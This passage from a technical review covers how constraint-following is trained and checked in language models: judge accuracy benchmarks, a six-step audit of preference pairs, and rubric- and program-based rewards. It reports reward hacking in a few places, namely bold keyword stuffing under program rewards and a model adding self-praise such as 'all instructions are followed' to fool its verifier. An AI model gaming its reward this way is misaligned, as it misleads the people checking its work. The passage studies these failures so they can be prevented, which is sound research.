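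The best evidence that these methods teach something useful comes from tests with unaltered instructions. SysBench's constraint types come from real system messages, and all four RPO models did better on it than the same models trained with DPO. HiR did better than training without replay on most benchmarks, including the realistic requests in CFBench. The people who write such requests did not compare the trained models' answers in any of these experiments, so the gains show better compliance with stated constraints but not whether users prefer the answers.

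## Checking whether the pairs are right

Whether a pair comes from sampling, revision or an edited instruction, developers have to establish which constraints each answer meets. They usually leave this to a judge model, which is more likely to make at least one error as instructions grow longer. If a judge is right on 95% of constraints and its errors are independent, then with ten constraints it gets every verdict right for 60% of single answers but only 36% of pairs, which need twenty verdicts.

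A wrong verdict does not always produce a wrong pair. Answer C meets all six constraints of the delivery notice, and Answer A breaks only the ban on apologies. If the developer keeps a pair only when the judge's verdicts show that one answer dominates, this judge produces the correct pair 72% of the time, no pair 26% of the time and a reversed pair 2% of the time. Mixed pairs are a bigger problem. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but one would appear to do so 15% of the time, because a single missed violation is enough to hide the conflict.

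If there are six constraints and answers meet each one 75% of the time, about 82% of the pairs that pass this judge are real dominance pairs. The share falls to 78% with ten constraints and 63% with twenty. Most of the remaining pairs are mixed, and few are reversed.

### How well judges rank answers

Real judges are often right on fewer than 95% of difficult constraints. Wen and colleagues built *IF-RewardBench* to measure judges' accuracy. They gathered about 24,600 instructions from a chat service, 14 public benchmarks and a language model that added constraints to simple requests. Filters and manual inspection reduced these to 3,978. Language models split each instruction into a list of constraints, and people corrected the lists. The final benchmark has 842 instructions, including 202 conversations and 247 instructions with system prompts.

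Two annotators independently checked each answer against each constraint, except for constraints a program could check. Another person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. The annotators at first agreed on 92% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.67 after correcting for chance. In a later review, the kappa between the annotators and the final verdicts was 0.87.

Wen and colleagues kept only dominance pairs that two reviewers both found correct and unambiguous. Some of the discarded pairs show that yes-or-no verdicts don't record how badly a response breaks a constraint. Notices of 85 and 200 words both break the 80-word limit, but the first exceeds it by much less. A notice that wins on another constraint may therefore be worse on length without the verdicts showing it. The whole benchmark cost about $15,000, or $1.64 for each of its 9,145 pairs.

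They tested 22 judges. General language models first judged whether each answer met each constraint in the list, and the share of constraints met determined the ranking of the answers. In a second test, most of these models compared whole answers in pairs without the list. Dedicated reward models took only the second test.

The table uses Kendall's rank correlation to show how closely the rankings matched the human one. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.609 would mean the judge orders about 80% of pairs correctly. The F1 score combines the share of violations the judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

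| Judge | F1 score on violations | Ranking by constraint | Ranking by overall comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | – | – | 0.133 |

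The Skywork model did best among the dedicated reward models. Judges were much better at recognising that an answer met a constraint than at finding violations. Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 score of 0.909 on met constraints and 0.681 on violated ones. This matters for preference pairs because every dominance pair depends on at least one violation.

Judges also did worse as the number of constraints rose. They handled numbers and formats better than style, and simple combinations of constraints better than sequences and conditions.

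Comparing whole answers worked particularly badly when the user's message contradicted the system prompt. In these cases, GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 one of −0.474, both worse than chance. Most judges preferred the answer that obeyed the user and broke the developer's rule. If the shop's system prompt forbids apologies and a customer demands one, such a judge may pick the notice that apologises.

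Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote helps a little. GLM-4.6's correlation in the constraint test rose from 0.422 with one vote to 0.484 with five or seven, and was 0.480 with nine. Qwen-3-32B's correlation never rose above 0.298. Reasoning affected GLM-4.6 more than voting did, and its correlation fell to 0.284 when Wen and colleagues switched reasoning off.

Overall comparison did slightly better than constraint verdicts for most of the strong judges when Wen and colleagues also had them pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. The answers GPT-5-mini picked by overall comparison met 85.7% of the constraints, compared with 83.8% for those it picked by constraint verdicts. This is possibly because several answers can tie on the number of constraints met, and the results of tied answers were averaged. A developer could use constraint verdicts to find dominance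 pairs, and overall comparison to choose among the top answers when they tie.

A judge can look much more reliable on an easier test. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 instructions with constraints that a program can check, and four answers to each. Wen and colleagues found that the Skywork model scored 64.4% on it, where guessing would give 25%. That score is weak evidence that the model can rank answers to more varied instructions, where its correlation was only 0.133.

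### One constraint per question

Wen and colleagues gave the judge the whole list of constraints at once. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking about each constraint separately. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on constraints that answers met and its accuracy on constraints that answers broke. Asking separately raised balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

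In all four cases the model explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. Without an explanation, GPT-4.1 reached only 75.5% on separate questions. Separate questions also need more calls, twelve instead of two for a pair of delivery notices. They may also help less with newer judges, because neither of these models was built for long reasoning.

Some newer judges still do badly on difficult cases. On the harder part of the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%, Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.0%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but its score is probably inflated because it was one of the two models that set the labels for these cases. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample from the whole benchmark.

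A verdict is more likely to be right when different judges agree on it. Four judges from several model families were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Setting disputed verdicts aside is therefore safer than settling them by vote.

### Verdicts that change

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with 141 instructions containing 653 constraints, of which people labelled 555 as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as broken. The judges labelled each constraint five times with some randomness. In separate tests without randomness, the researchers rearranged the judge's prompt or reworded the answer in ways that should not affect the verdict.

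The table shows the results for five of the judges. The average F1 score gives equal weight to the three labels. The "five runs" column shows the share of constraints on which at least one of the five verdicts differed, and the last two columns show how often a verdict changed after the edit.

| Judge | Accuracy | Average F1 | Five runs | Rearranged prompt | Reworded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
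| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's quality here because the answers met most constraints. A program that always replied "met" would be right 85.0% of the time, almost as often as the best judge, but its average F1 score would be only about 0.31. Judges had the most trouble with partly met constraints, which they labelled "met" more often than "partly met".

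A judge can give consistent verdicts without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdicts least across five runs but had a lower average F1 score than the larger models. With reasoning, its F1 score rose to 0.603, but the share of constraints on which its verdict changed also rose, from 2.9% to 14.1%.

For most judges, verdicts changed most often on instructions with two constraints, and longer instructions did not make verdicts less stable. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer lists of constraints may describe the task more explicitly. A developer should therefore test stability on short instructions too.

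### What unanimity costs

One way to deal with changing verdicts is to run the judge several times and keep only the cases where it always gives the same answer. *COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, 2026) did this with OpenOrca, a public training set of 4.2 million requests and answers. A language model labelled every answer five times as fulfilling the request or not. Removing the answers whose five labels disagreed cut only 3.97% of the data.

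The judge is much less consistent on the answers it flags. Of those that a single run marked as not fulfilling the request, 52% to 60% did not get that label in all five runs. These are the cases that matter for preference pairs, because a rejected answer must violate some part of the request.

Glass and Miron compared the labels with human ones on 450 answers, a third of them chosen from the disputed cases. Labels from a single run matched the human ones on 83.3% of the answers. Keeping only answers that received the same label in three runs raised agreement to 89.6% and left 345 answers. Requiring the same label in five runs raised it to 92.0% and left 300. Most of the improvement came from going from one run to three.

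Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. Human labellers judged that 13% of the answers flagged in all five runs did fulfil the request. A different model with the same prompt flagged only 19.5% of a larger sample of such answers, mainly because it accepted "the text does not say" as a reply. Two judges can therefore disagree about what a criterion means even when each is consistent.

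The loss is larger when a pair depends on several verdicts. In the delivery notice, only tone and apologies need a judge, so each pair needs four verdicts. If verdicts change independently at the rates that Lee and colleagues measured over five runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would give four unanimous verdicts for 76% of pairs and GPT-5.2 for 53%. With ten soft constraints, these shares would fall to 26% and 4%. Requiring unanimity on every constraint is therefore practical only when few of them need a judge.

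### How many synthetic pairs people confirm

In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people check finished pairs for models that work with both images and text. A large Qwen model wrote the chosen answers. To get the rejected ones, the researchers removed constraints from the instruction or edited the image to hide the relevant details.

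Two annotators reviewed 200 of these pairs, and both preferred the chosen answer in 80% of them (95% confidence interval: about 74% to 85%). The remaining 20% include pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so the share of reversed labels may be below 20%.

Training on the pairs still raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 57.3 to 66.1 on the researchers' own benchmark, but that benchmark came from the same pipeline as the training data. On IFEval, which contains only text, the score rose by 0.7 points. The study did not test whether removing the unconfirmed pairs would have improved the results.

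### An audit in six steps

A developer can combine these checks into an audit that starts with the cheapest.

1. **Run programs on the hard constraints.** For the pair with C as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one, a program counts 36 and 35 words and finds three bullets and the date in both notices. It then reads the order record, sees that the customer has paid and looks for the refund. The developer drops any pair in which the chosen answer does worse on one of these constraints. Programs cannot handle every constraint that involves counting. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles with at most eight words each, where code may fail to find the titles in the answer. A language model can extract the titles first and leave the counting to a program. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, describe a judge that combines the two by calling programs during its evaluation.

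2. **Judge the soft constraints one at a time.** The judge sees the instruction, one notice and one question, such as whether the notice apologises, and explains its reasoning before answering. The developer repeats each question three times and sets the pair aside if the verdicts differ. A second judge from another model family can catch some of the errors that the first one makes every time. Ideally, neither judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, because judges may favour text that resembles their own.

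3. **Flip one constraint and see whether the verdict flips.** If "Do not apologise" becomes "Apologise for the delay", C should now fail this constraint and A should pass. The verdicts on tone should stay the same. A judge that always replies "met" fails this test every time, although it would have scored 85% on *MCJudgeBench*. The developer can also change the answer instead of the instruction. To test judges, the researchers behind *SEQUOR* (2026) had models write one answer that deliberately satisfied a constraint and another that deliberately violated it. Deliberate violations may be easier to spot than natural ones, so passing the flip test does not prove that a judge will find subtle mistakes.

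4. **Compare length and general quality within pairs.** In *IF-RewardBench*, the better answer was longer in 49% of pairs, so a judge could gain nothing by favouring length. If the chosen answer is longer in 80% of a developer's pairs, the model may learn to write more instead of following instructions. The chosen answer should also do the main task at least as well as the rejected one. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, warn that rewarding constraints that are easy to check may push models away from the main task. A notice could meet all six constraints without ever telling the customer that the delivery is late.

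5. **Have people label a sample.** Two annotators compare about 200 randomly selected pairs without knowing which answer is marked as chosen. They also check each constraint, because an overall preference would not reveal a mixed pair. At the seven minutes per comparison measured for long answers, this takes about 47 hours in total. A smaller sample from the discarded pairs shows whether the earlier steps remove too many good ones.

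6. **Set a rejection threshold before seeing the results.** The developer might accept a batch only if people confirm at least 90% of 200 pairs. A batch in which people would confirm 85% of all pairs would then pass about 3% of the time, and one with 93% would pass about 96% of the time. No study here establishes 90% as the right figure. If the other 10% are all reversed, they cancel the effect of as many correct pairs at the start of DPO training, which leaves a net effect of about 80%. A stricter threshold makes sense when new pairs are cheap. For constraints on which people themselves often disagree, 90% may be out of reach, and the developer should clarify the constraint before blaming the judge.

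The audit might treat four pairs of delivery notices as follows.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | C wins on the apology and ties on everything else | Keep |
| A | B | A mentions the refund but apologises | Drop at step 1 or 2 |
| C | A notice with "We regret any inconvenience" | Verdicts on the apology differ between runs | Set aside at step 2 |
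| A notice that never mentions the delay | A | The chosen notice meets every constraint but fails at its main task | Drop at step 4 |

The third pair may be worth recovering. If the shop decides that an expression of regret counts as an apology, the developer can add this definition to the judge's question and rerun the judge on all the affected pairs.

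## Rewards that need no preference pairs

A developer who has a working check for every constraint can also train without preference pairs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several delivery notices, the checks score each one, and GRPO trains the model directly on those scores. Answers A and B each break one constraint, so they can get the same score, and nobody has to decide which is better. The developer stores instructions and checks but no answers, so the data do not become outdated when the model starts to write differently.

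### Rewards from programs

The simplest checks are short programs. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the IFEval benchmark from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. They wanted to avoid the cost of human evaluation and the possible bias of judge models. The same kind of program can supply a reward during training.

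A model trained in this way may learn only the types of constraint it has practised. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested for this with IFBench, whose 300 prompts contain 58 new types, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025, scored below 50%, although some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, but they also chose the new constraints to be difficult, which may explain part of the gap.

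They wrote 29 further constraint types for training, added up to six constraints to each existing request, and trained with GRPO. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints, so an answer gets partial credit for each one it meets. An 8-billion-parameter TÜLU 3 model rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Training on up to five or six constraints per request gave better results than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

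The numbers in the templates also affect performance. When the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20, the model did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same 31,751 prompts. For DPO, five other models answered the prompts, and each pair consisted of one answer that met every constraint and one that did not. The table gives the percentage scores after training.

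| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 3 after supervised training | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| TÜLU 3 after supervised training | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| TÜLU 3 after supervised training and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| TÜLU 3 after supervised training and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads DPO by nine to ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types also appear in the training data, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. Besides using a different form of reward, GRPO learned from the model's own answers, while DPO learned from other models' answers. Training DPO on pairs of the model's own answers might therefore have narrowed the gap.

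The experiment shows again how scarce good pairs are. The best of the five models met every constraint in 26% of its answers and the weakest in 6%. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so adding models to the pool helped less than one might expect.

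### When the constraints crowd out the task

A program that counts words does not check whether they make sense. In one prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues' paper, the model must work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer must also have at least 972 words, use "interview" five times and include several other keywords. The overtrained model's answer repeats the required keywords in bold, over and over.

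General quality fell too. On AlpacaEval 2, the TÜLU model dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues brought back a reward model trained on general preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the programs and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

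The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose programs check the length, bullets and date of a delivery notice, for one point each. A notice that repeats "12 March" in three bullets and says nothing else meets all three constraints but reads badly, so it gets 2.5. A well-written notice that exceeds the length limit, at 85 words, gets 3: two points from the programs and one from the reward model. The formula therefore stops the model from writing nonsense, but it also gives a good notice that breaks the length limit a higher reward than a bad one that keeps to it.

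The results show the same trade-off. With the mixed reward, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFEval reached only 86.1 and IFBench only 30. The model lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe it as slightly worse at following instructions. The training runs may have differed in length, which would account for some of the loss. The mixed reward also depends on preference pairs, although these can come from ordinary chat.

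### Adding a judge for soft constraints

Programs cannot check whether a notice is formal, so *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a judge model for everything else. The judge is QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. The team made 22,000 training instructions by constraint back-translation, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

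An answer gets a reward of 0.5 if it meets all the hard constraints and another 0.5 if the judge finds that it meets all the soft ones. Answer C gets 1. Answers A, B and D all have the right length, bullets and date but break soft constraints, so each gets 0.5, even though D breaks two and the others break one.

Peng and colleagues started from the supervised version of TÜLU 3, so their model can be compared with the finished TÜLU 3. Ai2 trained the finished model from the same starting point, first on about 271,000 preference pairs and then with program-based rewards.

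| Version of TÜLU 3 | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | CFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Then VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 72 | 22.0 |
| Then preference pairs and program rewards | 79.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 72 | 39.9 |

Without any pairs, VerIF did at least as well on these four instruction-following tests and slightly worse on a fifth, FollowBench (68.6 against 70.3). It did much worse on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the finished model had learned something about general quality from preference pairs that constraint checks did not provide. The CFBench figures are comparable only within the table, because Ren and colleagues later measured 41 for the VerIF model.

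Both kinds of check contributed. When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only the hard constraints, the CFBench score fell to 59, below its level before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data are soft, so this reward ignored most of them. When the judge checked everything, including word counts, the reward rose faster during training, but the IFEval score reached only 81.7. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge is easier to exploit than a program. Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with a larger model that does not reason at length lowered the IFEval score to 76.9.

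A reasoning judge is slow. With eight GPUs reserved for QwQ-32B, scoring a batch of 512 answers took about three minutes, or 80% of each training step. To reduce the compute needed, Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ's assessments. It needed one GPU and about two minutes per batch, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval and 70 on CFBench.

### Checks drawn from the instruction

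VerIF needs constraints that someone has already separated from the rest of the request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an automatic way to get them, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). A model writes a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions, and language models and code grade answers against it. RLCF ranks answers by these grades for preference tuning, so it still produces preference pairs. It needs a teacher model but no human labels.

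RLCF improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval, InFoBench, FollowBench and general conversation. The checklist scores agreed with human preferences about as well as many trained reward models did, but gave a stronger learning signal. A reward's accuracy on a preference test therefore doesn't fully predict how well a model will learn from it.

In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren and colleagues also did without the teacher's verdicts. Their curriculum adds constraints one at a time, which gives them labels for free. Suppose the model writes one notice without any request for a formal tone, and another after the developer adds that request. The method assumes that the second notice is formal and the first is not. It labels them 1 and 0 for this constraint and trains a small classifier $f$ to predict such labels. If $o_k$ is the answer written with constraint $c_k$ and $o_{k-1}$ the answer written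 without it, the loss is

$$-\sum_k \Big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\Big].$$

The classifier scores the soft constraints, programs check the hard ones, and the reward is the average over all constraints.

The assumption can fail in both directions. A notice to a customer is often formal even without a constraint requiring it, so the label 0 may be wrong. In a check of 50 groups of five answers, people's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the order in which the constraints had been added. This check tested the order of the answers, not each label. Agreement was lower for a similar assumption in *Step-by-Step Mastery*. However, training the classifier on human labels instead did not significantly improve accuracy.

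Ren and colleagues compared several sources of reward for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, including a conventional Bradley–Terry reward model. In the table, the rank correlation measures how closely each source agrees with human judgments of answers to instructions with five constraints. The last three columns give the model's benchmark scores after training.

| Reward for the soft constraints | Rank correlation | Speed relative to QwQ-32B | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
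|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 61.7 | 36 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 0.75 | 1 | 72.5 | 46 | 51.1 |
| VerIF's small judge | 0.61 | 5 | 69.1 | 41 | 41.6 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 0.49 | 93 | 65.6 | 40 | 39.4 |
| Classifier with free labels | 0.61 | 124 | 71.7 | 42 | 49.1 |

The classifier gave much better results than the Bradley–Terry model of the same size and came close to QwQ-32B on IFEval and FollowBench with a small fraction of the compute. Its rank correlation with human judgements matched that of VerIF's small judge, but training with it led to a FollowBench score 7.5 points higher, which again suggests that agreement with people does not fully predict training results. The approach still depends on a stronger model for its constraints, which GPT-4o wrote.

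### AdvancedIF and RIFL

Models wrote most of the constraints in these methods, but *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts and rubrics written by experts for a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Meta, where most of the researchers work, hired Surge AI for this. Annotators kept a prompt only if a model's answer to it failed. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, passed 77.9% of the time.

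He et al. then introduced rubric-based instruction-following learning, or RIFL, to extend expert judgement to more prompts than experts could label. RIFL uses three versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. One writes rubrics, another checks answers against them, and the third learns from the resulting rewards.

Experts wrote thousands of rubrics for a separate set of prompts to train the rubric writer. Another model then compared the rubric writer's criteria with expert ones on prompts kept out of training. The F1 score rose from 0.639 to 0.790. It combines the share of generated criteria that experts had also written with the share of expert criteria that the rubric writer found. If both shares are 79%, a generated rubric for the delivery notice would miss one or two of the six constraints, and if one of those is the ban on apologies, Answer A gets the full reward.

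The verifier's training data came from people who checked answers criterion by criterion and explained each verdict. Training it to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.656. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, with a reward for matching the human verdicts, then raised the score to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

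The third model answers prompts written by people and receives a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts every criterion and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of AdvancedIF prompts it passed.

| Part of AdvancedIF | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | Before | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request with at least six instructions | 402 | 7.4 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Instructions from earlier in a conversation | 736 | 6.1 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
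| System prompts | 507 | 9.8 | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| Average of the three parts | | | 51.4 | 58.1 |

The gains on other tests were smaller, at 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, and 0.1 points on IFEval. Surge also supplied the training prompts, so AdvancedIF probably resembles those prompts more closely than the other tests do.

In early experiments, the model learned to add self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the verifier wrongly rewarded some of them. To prevent this, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of odd artefacts such as long self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because the reward requires every criterion to be met, a self-praising answer now scores 0 if the verifier detects the praise, however well it follows the rest of the instruction.

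He and colleagues report that the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the untrained judge was easier to fool than the trained verifier. They support both claims with examples rather than measurements, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7-point gain depends on the extra criteria or the trained verifier.

### ComplexConstraints

RIFL uses expert rubrics to train a model that writes more rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses expert rubrics directly as the reward. All four authors work for Surge AI, which sells data of this kind.

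Their training set has 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each and a median of 19. For each prompt, one expert drafted the task and a reference answer, the criteria came from that answer, and a second expert reviewed the result. The researchers also tested each criterion on the judge by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then making sure the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the researchers defined the term more narrowly.

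Mehta and colleagues advise against splitting criteria too finely. In the delivery notice, if checking the order record and mentioning refunds were separate criteria, a notice that offers a refund to someone who has not paid would get half the credit. Using one criterion for the whole rule avoids this.

The reward allows for three kinds of criteria. With $s_c = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it does not, it is

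$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c + \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c - \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1 - s_c).$$

The first term is the share of required criteria that the answer meets. Meeting bonus criteria can raise the score, but ignoring them doesn't lower it. Penalty criteria can only lower it. Suppose a delivery notice meets all six requirements and earns a bonus for including a contact number, but breaks a penalty criterion by inventing details. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it scores 0.7. For instruction following, Mehta and colleagues treated every criterion as required and set both weights to zero. Chang and colleagues got long, repetitive answers after adding optional criteria, which suggests that bonuses need care.

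Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF | Prompts passed in full | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge | Tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering instructions | Tasks passed | 23.6% | 45.7% |

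The model gained 15.5 points on the held-out prompts, which brought it level with an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that met 73.9% of the criteria. The largest gain in the table was on conversations, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that conversations and the training prompts both require a model to keep track of many demands at once.

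These figures come from a single training run. Surge also supplied the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, although Mehta and colleagues describe it as independently designed, so MultiChallenge is better evidence of transfer. They note that their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF exceeds RIFL's 6.7, but acknowledge that the starting models and training methods differ. They did not train on model-written rubrics for the same prompts, so the experiment shows that expert rubrics work but not how much better they are than cheaper ones.

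A separate public benchmark has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. On 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Surge's continuously updated leaderboard, having met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. If failures were independent, a model that met about 96% of the criteria would pass about 40% of the tasks. With so few prompts, a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

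### Partial credit

He et al. found that the all-or-nothing reward worked better than rewarding the share of criteria met, with an average score of 58.1 on AdvancedIF compared with 53.6. Mehta et al. used partial credit. The delivery notices show why the choice matters when GRPO turns the two rewards into advantages.

| Notice | Constraints met | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
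|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 of 6 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| A | 5 of 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.83 | 0 |
| D | 4 of 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | −1.41 |

The all-or-nothing reward discourages A as much as D, although A is better. If the model had not written C, it would learn nothing from the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit would still give A and B an advantage of +0.71 each, reinforcing both even though one apologises and the other omits the refund.

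He and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result. The all-or-nothing reward matches the way AdvancedIF scores answers, and partial credit may pass on more of the verifier's errors. The second reason is doubtful in a simple model. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the same hypothetical judge as before catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the criteria that are met. A perfect answer then gets the all-or-nothing reward 60% of the time, and an answer with one violation gets it 13% of the time. Relative to the random variation in each reward, the all-or-nothing reward separates these two answers about as well as partial credit does. Partial credit is much better at separating an answer with one violation from an answer with two.

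The result is also less consistent than the averages suggest. Partial credit scored 64.4 on instructions from earlier in a conversation, eight points above the all-or-nothing reward. Its average was lower because it scored only 49.8 on single requests, worse than before training. He and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two rewards, but its printed average of 55.7 does not match its three scores, which average 52.8. Partial credit did slightly better in the experiments by Zhang, Yao and colleagues on replaying failures.

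The starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of AdvancedIF, so a group of its answers to similar prompts would usually contain both successes and failures. Qwen3-4B met 57.9% of the criteria in ComplexConstraints. If failures were independent, it would satisfy a 19-criterion rubric about once in 32,000 attempts. Real failures cluster, so the true rate is higher, but an all-or-nothing reward would probably still be zero for nearly every group. A developer could start with partial credit and switch to an all-or-nothing reward once perfect answers become common, though neither study tested this.

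### What rubrics miss

Both rewards assume that a list of criteria captures what makes an answer good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work, judged by qualities such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers scored three answers with an expert rubric for some tasks and compared the answers in pairs for others. The study then measured how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

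| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons did better on every measure. The gap in rank correlation overstates their advantage, because each task has only three quality levels and a small difference in average scores can reverse the order of two of them. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same points. The rubrics seem to have covered what all the answers contained rather than what distinguished them. Comparisons also did better when GPT-5.4 replaced the lawyers.

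The better answers were usually longer, which complicates the result. In a follow-up with 300 comparisons, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing appeared to be associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have favoured the better answer about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. But this adjustment may be too severe, since a thorough legal answer often has to be longer. Yang and colleagues also did not adjust the rubric scores in the same way.

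The experiment concerns the overall quality of legal work rather than compliance with stated constraints. On *IF-RewardBench*, where the constraints determine which answer is better, judge models ranked answers more accurately when given a list of them. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgement, so it is unknown whether the lawyers' comparisons would also make the better reward.

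### Expert criteria and reliable verifiers

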